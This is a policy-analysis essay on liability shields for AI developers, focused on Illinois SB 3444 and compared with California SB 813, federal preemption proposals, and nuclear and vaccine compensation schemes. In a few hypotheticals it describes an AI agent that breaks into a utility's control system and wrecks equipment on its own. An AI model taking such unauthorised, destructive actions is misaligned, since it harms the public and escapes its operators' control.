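Ohio's law protects a company only if it meets the requirement to "create, maintain, and comply with" a written program, with no cutoff date. The law provides an affirmative defense, so the company must prove it met the conditions, but if it does, it wins even against victims who could prove negligence. The closed report would make compliance hard to prove. The developer could best reply that it handled thousands of other reports properly, and the Ohio statute sets no number of lapses that amounts to noncompliance. Utah requires only that a company "reasonably" comply with its program, which makes that argument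 easier. But Utah's exception for ignored warnings fits this case almost exactly, since the developer had notice of the flaw and a known remedy, and the flaw led to the attack.

Connecticut chose a smaller reward. Its legislators considered an affirmative defense, but trial lawyers objected that it would unfairly favor companies, according to Government Technology's *Carrot or Stick*. The state instead protects companies with good security programs from punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. The protection doesn't apply if the company was grossly negligent. Curtiss doubts that this is enough to interest hospitals. A similar rule for AI catastrophes would still let victims recover their medical costs and lost wages.

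A rebuttable presumption of due care gives a developer little protection in a negligence case. A court starts by assuming that the developer was careful, but victims already have to prove that it was careless, and the unanswered email would be good evidence of that. The presumption matters more when victims know only that something went wrong and ask the court to infer carelessness from the accident itself, as in Lior's example of the self-driving car that runs a red light.

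### What became of SB 813

SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in California in 2025, went through several of these designs before it became law. Private panels would have set voluntary public safety standards, according to his office's *McNerney Introduces Bill*. If a panel certified a model, anyone sued over physical injuries or property damage caused by that model would have had an affirmative defense, except against claims of intentional misconduct. Unlike SB 3444, the bill would therefore have excused recklessness. It would have covered businesses that used a model as well as its developer.

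The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) uses a fleet of self-driving cars to illustrate the problem. A company notices serious safety problems in a certified AI system but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not recover damages from the fleet company or the developer. The state could cancel the certifying panel's authority, but this would not help the family.

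The committee also doubted that the panels would stay strict, because they would compete for developers' business and each would have a reason to be more lenient than its rivals. Fathom, the organization that sponsored the bill, hoped to run a panel itself. A group of academics and civil society experts replied that independent specialists could keep standards up to date in a field that changes too quickly for ordinary agencies.

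The most persuasive objection came from the Consumer Attorneys of California, who pointed out that a company can already tell a court it followed good standards, and the court can give that whatever weight it deserves. An automatic defense therefore makes a difference mainly when the standards were poor. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because juries sometimes blame careful companies, but supporters need to show that such mistakes are common.

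McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that covered only developers. The committee then approved the bill 10 to 0, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). When Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, it no longer included the presumption. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit under the new standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over AI harm. SB 1047 used almost exactly the same formula, although it began by adding to developers' duties, while SB 813 began by offering them immunity.

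The new law also deals with part of the conflict of interest. Auditors may charge the companies they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result. An auditor could still worry that a client it criticizes will hire another auditor next year.

Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security told Government Technology that legislators may find incentives easier to pass than regulations, because industry often fights regulation. California's experience offers little support for this. The state's Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed SB 813 even when it offered near-total immunity, partly because they found its standards unclear or wanted industry to have more say in them. California passed SB 53's disclosure requirements without offering a liability shield.

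### When disclosure can replace liability

The federal *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, introduced that June by Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed protection in a setting where disclosure makes more sense. It would have protected developers when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used an AI product for a client and the product made an error. In return, developers would have had to publish a technical description of the product and the instructions that shape its behavior, and tell professionals about its known weaknesses. The bill would not have protected developers who were reckless or committed willful misconduct.

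The RISE Act would not have covered the bioweapon attack. Suppose instead that a researcher warns the same developer in June that its medical model confuses the doses of two drugs, and in August a doctor relies on the model and harms a patient. Under the act, the developer would have had 30 days to update its documents after discovering a "new and material failure mode". It would have lost its immunity if it missed the deadline and the missing update caused the injury. But the developer could argue that it never "discovered" the flaw, because the employee who received the warning did not believe it.

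However, the developer could probably have kept its immunity without fixing the flaw if it had added a clear warning within 30 days. That is defensible because a doctor who reads the warning can check the dose. Sen. Lummis argued in her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that disclosure lets professionals make informed decisions about their tools and that they remain responsible for their advice.

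The same reasoning does not work for SB 3444. A commuter cannot avoid a nerve-gas attack by reading the developer's safety protocol. Regulators, journalists and business customers might read it and press the developer to improve, but SB 3444 did not give them the power to require improvements.

Congress does not seem to have taken up Lummis's offer. FYI's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no cosponsors and no action beyond the bill's introduction.

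### Whether such defenses have changed what companies do

Ohio's law has been in force since 2018, and at least six other states have passed data-security safe harbors. There is still no good evidence that these laws have made companies more careful. Sager, who supports them, told Government Technology that it was unclear how many companies were improving their security in response.

Senator Bob Hackett, who co-sponsored Ohio's law, told the magazine that he knew of no court case testing it. Curtiss repeated this in January 2026 but relied on Hackett's remark, so the repetition adds no newer evidence. The law may have discouraged some people from suing, as Hackett's supporters would hope. But fewer lawsuits would not show that companies had become more careful, since a shield that protected careless companies would also reduce lawsuits.

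Research on disclosure requirements is not encouraging either. Between 2003 and 2018, every state passed a law requiring companies to notify people whose data had been exposed in a breach. Supporters expected the publicity to push companies to improve their security. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no systematic evidence that the laws reduced breaches. Those laws make companies report a failure after it happens, whereas a safety plan describes precautions in advance, so the finding is only a reason not to assume that publicity is enough. Researchers could study the safe harbors in a similar way, because states adopted them in different years and data breaches are common enough to compare their rates.

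## Whether a shield is needed for uniform national rules

OpenAI's main public argument for SB 3444 was consistency between states. Caitlin Niedermeyer told Illinois senators that inconsistent state requirements could create "friction without meaningfully improving safety", according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. A legislator could agree, and share Niedermeyer's hope that state laws would lead to federal ones, but still wonder why injured people should lose their claims for the rules to be consistent.

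### The case for one set of safety rules

A frontier developer normally releases the same model across the country. If ten states each require a different safety test, the developer must pay for ten, and the last nine may find nothing the first missed. The staff who run them could have been fixing known problems instead. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, adds in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that a patchwork of state rules is hard for regulators to enforce and diverts resources from safety, especially at start-ups and small companies. The point about small companies is weak here, because few of them can afford to train a frontier model.

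The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which depends on the group's assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI. The group also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but these cover AI of all kinds. Only California, New York and Illinois have the kind of frontier safety law that Niedermeyer was discussing, so the estimate is little help in judging SB 3444.

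Those three laws are also fairly similar. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in the United States and abroad, that developers should publish safety frameworks. Some differences remain. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California's SB 53 generally gives them 15 days. A developer can meet both deadlines by reporting to both states within 72 hours, so this difference adds little work, far less than fifty different lists of required tests would.

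### Safety duties and damages are separate

SB 3444's recognition of EU, federal and other states' frameworks made it easier for developers to qualify for the shield. It did not spare them duplicate work in meeting a legal duty, because the bill did not require them to publish anything. They would also have faced no extra paperwork in Illinois if the state had passed nothing.

The bill's expiry clause also fits badly with the idea that uniform rules need a shield. The clause would have ended developers' protection from damages just as the country got national safety rules, though supporters may have expected Congress to provide a new shield.

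California and New York set similar safety duties without giving developers immunity. California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires large developers to publish how they use national and international standards and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These duties add to those in other laws and do not limit anyone's existing rights or remedies. New York's RAISE Act also leaves existing claims in place.

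Only the attorney general can enforce the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Any protection this gives companies from private lawsuits is much narrower than a shield, because victims can still bring negligence claims.

SB 53 also shows how a state can reduce duplicate reporting without changing developers' liability for damages. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's, and a developer that follows the federal rule then counts as complying with the state rule.

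By July 2026, OpenAI was describing a route to national rules that did not include a shield. Under what Lehane called "reverse federalism", states pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard, which Congress can then adopt. Lehane listed the essential elements as published safety frameworks with risk assessments, incident reporting and independent audits. OpenAI had disavowed SB 3444's liability clause by then, so it may have omitted a shield for political reasons as much as because it had changed its mind. Even so, it is hard to argue that uniform rules require a shield when the bill's main corporate supporter proposed a way to get them without one.

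The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a developer's policy blueprint, apparently OpenAI's, that combines federal preemption with liability for severe harms and "no blanket safe harbor". The paper notes that the blueprint covers preemption in much more detail than liability, which it states as a single principle. It treats liability as the part that would attach consequences to the other obligations.

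### One attack in three states

An Illinois shield would also have done little to make developers' liability uniform. Suppose an attacker uses a model to make nerve gas and releases it on the same morning in Chicago, Indianapolis and Milwaukee. The gas injures 70 people in Illinois, 50 in Indiana and 30 in Wisconsin, and their losses average $10 million per person. The developer, based in California, was careless but not reckless and met SB 3444's conditions.

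Each group of victims could probably sue in its own state. In Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a company that serves a state's market can be sued in that state when its product injures a resident there. In personal injury cases, courts usually apply the law of the state where the injury happened unless another state has a stronger connection to the case. An Indiana court would therefore probably apply Indiana law and disregard Illinois's shield. Moving the case to federal court would not help the developer, because federal judges generally follow the choice-of-law rules of the state where they sit.

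The developer might point out that the Constitution requires each state to give "full faith and credit" to the laws of the others. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in Pacific Employers Insurance Co. v. Industrial Accident Commission (1939). A Massachusetts statute limited an employee to that state's remedies, but the injury happened in California, and the Court let California apply its own law.

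Even an Illinois court might not apply the shield to the Indiana victims. In Townsend v. Sears, Roebuck & Co. (2007), a lawn tractor injured a child in Michigan. The Illinois Supreme Court applied Michigan law, although Sears had its headquarters in Illinois.

The Illinois victims would have a reason to sue elsewhere, most obviously in California, where the developer is based. California judges decide which state's law applies by comparing the interests of the states involved. In McCann v. Foster Wheeler (2010), the California Supreme Court applied an Oklahoma law that protected a company from a claim over asbestos exposure in Oklahoma. That decision would help the developer, but if the careless testing happened in California, the victims could reply that California has its own interest in how companies there behave.

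| Victims | Where they sue | Law the court would probably apply | Does the shield apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 in Illinois | Illinois | Illinois | Yes, if the court counts casualties in other states |
| The same 70 | California | Illinois or California | Uncertain |
| 50 in Indiana | Indiana | Indiana | Probably not |
| 30 in Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Probably not |

The shield would remove at most $700 million of the $1.5 billion in claims, and only if the court counted the casualties in Indiana and Wisconsin, because the 70 in Illinois are too few to meet the bill's threshold. In a disaster that injured people evenly across the country, it would affect less than 4 percent of claims, because less than 4 percent of Americans live in Illinois.

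Other states might have copied the shield, which would have made liability more uniform over time. Until most of them did, people who suffered the same injuries in the same attack would have had different rights depending on which state they were in.

### Tort law is a patchwork too

Supporters of a shield could reply that liability already varies by state. Suppose juries in Illinois and Indiana both find the attacker 80 percent at fault and the developer 20 percent. The attacker has no money, and each victim has $4 million in medical costs and $6 million in other losses. Illinois would generally make the developer pay all of the medical costs and a fifth of the rest, or $5.2 million per victim. Indiana would generally make it pay a fifth of everything, or $2 million.

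Juries in different states could also disagree about whether the same weapons filter was good enough. A large verdict can change a company's conduct as effectively as a regulation can, so even if states passed matching safety statutes, developers would still answer to juries in fifty states. On this view, only a national rule would settle developers' legal obligations, since Illinois could not have done so and neither can California or New York.

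The argument for uniform rules is a reasonable one for Congress to consider, but it does not support a shield in one state. Congress can set a national rule, as it did when it ended manufacturers' liability for small planes once the planes were 18 years old. A national rule need not favor developers, because a single negligence standard with a single method of dividing damages would be just as uniform as a shield.

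Differences in tort law are also easier for a developer to handle than conflicting safety rules. One state could require a report in a form that another state rejects, but negligence law in every state requires reasonable care. A developer that adopts careful practices nationwide should usually meet that standard in all fifty states, though a jury could still disagree. Carmakers have sold the same models nationwide under varying tort laws for about a century.

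### What the White House asked Congress to do

On March 20, 2026, about six weeks after Cunningham filed SB 3444, the White House published its proposal for national rules, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It recommended that Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". It argued that states should not regulate AI development at all, because development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security.

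The White House's AI framework also recommended that states not be allowed to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that the framework would shield developers from lawsuits. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* more cautiously called the proposal "something like a liability shield". The law firm Alston & Bird found the proposal's reach unclear, and CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* objected that the areas where the framework would bar state laws were broad and left many questions unanswered.

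The narrower reading fits the text better. Penalizing a company normally means punishing it, for example with a fine, while ordinary damages compensate the victim. The framework would also let states keep enforcing "laws of general applicability" against AI developers, and negligence law applies to nearly everyone. On this reading, Illinois could not fine a developer for an attacker's crime, but a victim could still sue over the developer's own careless testing.

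If Congress adopted the broader reading, developers would get more protection from claims over other people's crimes than SB 3444 offered. The framework sets no minimum number of casualties, so the protection could cover a nerve-gas attack that injured 60 people, or a single shooting. It does not require developers to publish a safety plan in return and has no exception for recklessness. It would give less protection to a developer whose AI agent broke into a utility's control system on its own, because there might be no third party to blame.

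### Where federal preemption stands

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a general law overriding state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband funds.

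An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and the administration has not yet obtained a court ruling that settles the question. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, but Colorado replaced the act in May before a judge ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as preempted where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

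Members of Congress have proposed narrower preemption. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a June draft, the Great American AI Act, that would block state laws specifically regulating AI model development for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written because of its sweeping preemption.

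Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as targets. But the bill would preserve generally applicable laws, which should include negligence law. If Illinois had passed SB 3444, the federal duties would probably also have triggered its expiry clause.

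The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), does contain a shield, but for auditors. Victims of a catastrophe could not sue the licensed organization that had assessed the model, except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. They would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in an ordinary negligence case. The shield might persuade more organizations to assess models, but it would also give them less reason to do it carefully.

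In November, Trahan proposed replacing the preemption clause with a federal minimum, or "floor", that would leave more protective state laws in force. Broadband Breakfast reported on November 29 that the full text was not yet public. A floor would give developers less uniformity than the July version, because any state could still add stricter rules.

Federal safety rules can also block some lawsuits without an explicit shield. In Geier v. American Honda Motor Co. (2000), the Supreme Court barred a claim that Honda should have installed an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of safety restraint. The Court did so even though the statute preserved common-law liability. An AI developer could likewise argue that a claim is barred if federal rules deliberately left the choice of safeguards to companies. But in Wyeth v. Levine (2009), the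 Court allowed a patient to sue over a drug warning that regulators had approved, because federal law let the manufacturer strengthen it. Members of Congress who want national safety rules that don't shield developers should state that the rules are minimums and that complying with them does not bar a negligence claim.

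## Who would pay after a catastrophe

A disaster can happen even when a developer is careful, and its victims will need medical treatment no matter who was to blame. Compensating victims, making developers careful, and finding out publicly what went wrong are separate problems. For example, a tax-funded relief program could compensate every victim in full without charging a careless developer anything or revealing its mistakes.

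### A $10 billion loss under three sets of rules

Suppose an attacker uses a model to make a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures 1,000 people in Illinois. The victims' losses average $10 million each, or $10 billion in total. The developer was careless but not reckless, and the victims can prove negligence. The developer also met SB 3444's publishing conditions. The victims can reach only $2.7 billion of the developer's assets and a $300 million liability policy, or $3 billion in total.

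By the time the case ends, health insurers have spent $2.5 billion on the victims' care, and public programs such as Medicaid have spent $1.5 billion. The victims have borne the other $6 billion. Health insurers and public programs can usually claim repayment from a patient's damages, so the table applies the same recovery rate to everyone.

| Who bears the loss | Ordinary negligence law | SB 3444 | Compulsory insurance and an industry pool |
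|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | $4.2 billion | $6 billion | Nothing |
| Victims' health insurers | $1.75 billion | $2.5 billion | Nothing |
| Public programs | $1.05 billion | $1.5 billion | Nothing |
| The careless developer | $2.7 billion | Nothing | $1.9 billion |
| The developer's liability insurer | $300 million | Nothing | $500 million |
| Other developers | Nothing | Nothing | $7.6 billion |

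Under ordinary negligence law, the developer would go bankrupt and everyone it owed would recover 30 cents on the dollar. The victims' lawyers would probably take about a third of their clients' $1.8 billion.

SB 3444 would have left victims and those who paid for their care with the whole $10 billion loss. The shield would have cost them $3 billion of that, because the developer could not have paid the other $7 billion even if it were liable. When a disaster's losses far exceed the developer's assets, victims need another source of money with or without a shield.

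SB 3444 did not create a compensation fund or require insurance. Illinois has a compensation program for victims of violent crime, but it pays at most $45,000 per person, less than half a percent of the average loss in this example. Congress might have stepped in, as it did after the September 11 attacks, when a federal fund paid about $7 billion to injured people and the families of the dead. But victims could not have counted on Congress to act, and taxpayers would have borne the cost if it did.

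The last column assumes each developer must carry a $500 million policy and five developers split any damages above that amount equally. Victims receive far more, but the careless developer pays $800 million less than it would under negligence law, and its four rivals together pay $7.6 billion for a mistake they did not make. Legislators could make this fairer by charging riskier developers more, or by letting the pool recover money from the member at fault.

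### How the nuclear industry's fund works

Nuclear power has had a pool of this kind since 1975, when Congress added one to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the act encouraged private investment by capping what each plant's operator could owe. The act is therefore also a liability shield, and a supporter of SB 3444 could fairly cite it as a precedent. But Congress also arranged for money to compensate victims, at first mainly from the government and later from the operators.

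If a reactor accident did $10 billion of damage to the public, the first $500 million would come from private insurance, which the operator must carry for each site. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes this amount as the most that insurers will sell. The average premium for a single-reactor site was about $1.1 million in 2025.

Every operator in the country then shares the remaining $9.5 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts 95 reactors in the pool, so operators pay $100 million per reactor, and a well-run plant pays as much as the damaged one. Each reactor's share cannot exceed about $158 million, which limits the pool to about $15 billion.

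Operators pay into the pool only after an accident, so the regulator has to make sure they could find the money. The eCFR's *Title 10*, which contains the federal nuclear regulations, requires each operator to show every year that it could pay, for example with a bond, a letter of credit or its cash flow. If an operator defaults, the commission can pay on its behalf, take a lien on its property and suspend its license.

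Victims might still wait a long time. The regulations limit payments into the pool to about $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting $9.5 billion would take more than four years. Once payouts pass 15 percent of the pool, a federal court must also approve a plan for who gets paid first.

For a larger accident, operators may owe a surcharge of up to 5 percent, which brings the total available to about $16.3 billion. Beyond that, Congress must consider whether victims need more relief, but the law does not guarantee any. The amounts in the commission's July 2025 backgrounder match those in the regulations in force in August 2026. Congress has extended the act through 2065.

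The best-known test came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families, reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses. They paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million then available in the first layer, so the operators' pool was not needed.

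The insurance did not help people who could not prove that the plant had harmed them. Federal courts rejected the main claims that radiation from the plant had caused cancer, because the plaintiffs lacked adequate evidence. An AI pool would likewise not help victims who could not show that a model contributed to an attack, unless legislators relaxed that requirement.

### What nuclear power has that AI lacks

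Weil told Politico that he opposed copying only the financial half of the nuclear system. According to PPC Land, he said that scientists know fairly well which regulations prevent nuclear disasters but have reached no such consensus about AI. He argued that government cover for extreme AI risks without nuclear-style regulation would therefore be "like giving up on policy for mitigating those risks".

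This objection is strong against taxpayer cover, since a reactor needs a federal license and a frontier model does not. It is weaker against a pool that developers fund themselves, because each member would have a reason to watch the others. In the year of the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. SB 3444 would have limited developers' liability without the fund or the licensing regulator that the nuclear system has.

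An AI pool would also be harder to run than a nuclear one. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) points out that reactors are few, in known locations and overseen by one regulator, whereas a single faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. Legislators would need to define in advance which losses count as one event.

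Five developers would make a more fragile pool than the owners of 95 reactors. To raise the same total, each developer would owe $1.9 billion, compared with $100 million per reactor, possibly just after the disaster had wiped out much of the industry's value. Foreign companies that release free, downloadable models might never join the pool, and an attacker could use one of their models.

### Shields for vaccines and anti-terrorism products

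The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 restricted claims against vaccine makers but created a fund to pay injured people. Congress passed it after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market. The money comes from a tax on each vaccine dose of 75 cents for every disease it prevents. Claimants file against the federal government and do not have to prove that anyone was careless. For listed injuries that appear within a set time, the law presumes that the vaccine caused them. The program has paid more than $5 billion, though it caps compensation for pain and suffering at $250,000.

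A no-fault fund suits vaccines because even a well-made vaccine occasionally harms someone. In the bioweapon case, somebody was careless, but a similar fund could pay the victims without any court examining how the developer had tested its model. Legislators who also wanted accountability would need to provide for it separately, for example with a public investigation.

The SAFETY Act of 2002 protects companies that sell anti-terrorism products, such as baggage scanners, from some claims after a terrorist attack. A seller must first submit its product to the Department of Homeland Security, which evaluates it and decides how much insurance the seller must carry. That amount is normally the most that victims can recover from the seller. If the product passes a stricter review, the seller also gets a defense that may defeat the claims completely.

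Some victims might therefore get no more under the SAFETY Act than under SB 3444, but a government agency would at least have judged the product before the attack. SB 3444's federal option required only that an agency have access to the models.

Few victims have faced the SAFETY Act in court. MGM Resorts invoked it after the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas because its security contractor had federal certification. MGM settled with the victims for $800 million before any court decided whether the act applied.

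### What insurers cover now

A law that requires insurance works only if insurers sell the coverage, and they have become less willing to cover AI. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups filed to exclude AI claims from business policies, and that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests by April 2026. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Not every insurer with permission to exclude AI will do so, and AIG said it had no current plans to.

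These exclusions would have made SB 3444 harsher for some victims. In the earlier chemical plant example, the shield would probably have left the 150 injured people with only the plant's owner to sue. If the owner's insurance policy excluded AI, the victims could collect only from the owner's own assets. The owner would also struggle to recover what it paid them, because OpenAI's standard business terms cap what OpenAI owes a customer at the previous 12 months' fees.

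Many insurance policies neither include nor exclude AI. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents may come from conventional policies not designed for them. The figure comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report by the AI insurance firm AIUC and researchers from several organizations, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Victims might therefore collect something from these policies, but perhaps only after years of disputes over their wording.

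Developers can buy insurance, but for far less than $10 billion. Specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million in cover. Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026) reports that when Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it warned that its insurance might not give "sufficient coverage" for the harm an AI incident could cause. Insurers could lack the expertise as well as the capacity to cover such losses, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

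Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). A copyright claim is a different kind of risk, but the settlement was less than a sixth of the loss in the bioweapon example.

Some experts expect the insurance gap to close. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI are exaggerated or unwarranted, because a market will develop as it did for cyberattacks. The cyber market took about 20 years to mature, though. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that AI insurance could develop faster, with insurers offering policies with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates. For catastrophes, it says, developers may still need a jointly owned insurer, bonds whose investors lose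 money after a disaster, or government cover.

### Requiring developers to carry insurance

Under Bullock's proposal for compulsory insurance, victims could collect from the insurer even if the developer had gone bankrupt. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has also called for compulsory insurance like that required of nuclear plant operators.

An insurance requirement would have been almost useless alongside SB 3444's shield, because liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes and a shielded developer owes nothing. Weil and Arnold (2025) made the same point more generally in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, telling California's advisers that insurance probably will not work without liability.

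The main objection to Bullock's idea is that insurers don't sell enough cover. Requiring a $10 billion policy that nobody sells would in effect ban frontier models in Illinois, while a $300 million policy would cover 3 percent of the loss in the example. An industry pool is one way around this problem. CSIS favors a layered system and cites a sketch from the AIUC report, with about $500 million in private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. The federal government would backstop both, but CSIS recommends gathering data on AI losses before Congress decides how much to promise.

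It is also doubtful that insurers would make developers safer. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) are pessimistic in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, partly because cyber insurers competed on price, checked their customers' security superficially and routinely reimbursed ransom payments to hackers. A reply published by the Institute for Law & AI is more hopeful. The dispute matters less to victims, because a policy that doesn't improve safety can still pay for their treatment.

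No state appears to have required frontier developers to carry catastrophe insurance by early December 2026.

### The New York and Rhode Island bills

Weil worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on bills that would instead make it easier to win a case against a developer. Senator Victoria Gu and Representative Lauren Carson sponsored the Rhode Island bill, according to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025).

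The Rhode Island bill would make developers liable for harm that their systems cause to people who were not using them. Victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless. The new liability would not apply if the user caused the harm intentionally or negligently, or if the developer showed that the system had met the standard of care for a human doing the same task.

New York's bill is similar but covers only developers of very large models that cost more than $100 million, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025). The bill would apply if the system did something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a human did it, and the user neither intended nor could reasonably have anticipated that conduct.

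For autonomous systems, New York's bill does nearly the opposite of SB 3444. In the earlier example of the AI agent that wrecked a utility's equipment, SB 3444 would probably shield the developer because the same conduct would be a crime if a person did it. Under New York's bill, that fact would help make the developer liable.

But neither bill would help the victims of the bioweapon attack, because the attacker intended the harm, so they would presumably still have to rely on ordinary negligence law. Comparing a model with a careful human will also get harder as models do more work that no human could do. New York's bill adds a defense for a "capabilities failure", and lawyers could argue for years over whether a failure came from a lack of capability or a lack of care.

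The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, published its own model bill for strict liability in July. It argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the developer holds the evidence about how an AI model was designed and tested. That is a good reason to make cases easier to win. But if the developer has only $3 billion, victims could not collect more than that even under strict liability.

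The New York Assembly sent its bill to the science and technology committee on January 7, 2026. Neither state appears to have enacted its bill by early December.

### Punitive damages for risks too large to insure

Some disasters would be too large for any developer or insurer to pay for. In a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposed making developers pay for such risks before a disaster happens. Courts would award punitive damages when the same kind of carelessness caused a smaller accident that the developer could still afford to pay for.

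Suppose a careless way of running AI agents leads to one $23 billion disaster for every 100 accidents that cost $10 million each. The developer could pay only $3 billion of the disaster's cost, leaving $20 billion unpaid. A court would therefore add a hundredth of the unpaid amount, $200 million, to the damages for each small accident. SB 3444 would not have blocked such an award, because an accident that small would normally fall far below the bill's thresholds.

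The US Constitution might block this punitive award. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional, and this one is 20 times that compensation. In Philip Morris USA v. Williams (2007), it ruled that a jury may not punish a company for harming people outside the case. Illinois allows punitive damages only for conduct worse than ordinary negligence, so legislators would have to change that rule to make a merely careless developer pay them.

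Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and experts could easily disagree about it by a factor of 100. If there were one disaster for every 10,000 small accidents instead of every 100, the right award would be $2 million instead of $200 million.

Weil's proposal has a more basic problem as a way to compensate victims, because the money would normally go to people hurt in the small accident, perhaps years before anyone was hurt in the large one. Illinois law already lets a judge direct part of a punitive award to a state agency, so legislators could send some of the award to a catastrophe fund instead. As of early December 2026, no state appears to have adopted the proposal.

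## How OpenAI changed its position and what Illinois enacted

In the second week of May 2026, OpenAI sent the Illinois Senate new written testimony about the state's AI bills. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who had testified for SB 3444 in April, wrote, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* published parts of the testimony and reported that OpenAI had endorsed SB 315, a stricter bill that Anthropic also supported.

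Niedermeyer wrote that OpenAI had backed SB 3444 because it offered a path toward matching national standards. Niedermeyer added that the company had been "silent" on the safe harbor and that "some took it as an endorsement of a no liability framework".

Some of what OpenAI said in April fits this account. Niedermeyer's reported testimony was about inconsistent state rules, and spokesperson Jamie Radice talked about reducing serious harm. Neither is on record defending the liability shield.

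Other facts fit it less well. Radice said that OpenAI supported "approaches like this", and the company says it raised no objection to the liability clause. Transformer also reports that the bill's sponsor, Bill Cunningham, had described SB 3444 as "an initiative of OpenAI", so the company probably knew the bill's contents before he filed it.

It is also hard to support the rest of SB 3444 without the shield, because the bill's publishing rules are only conditions for the protection. Early drafts, or emails between OpenAI and Cunningham's office, would show who wrote the shield clause and whether anyone at the company questioned it.

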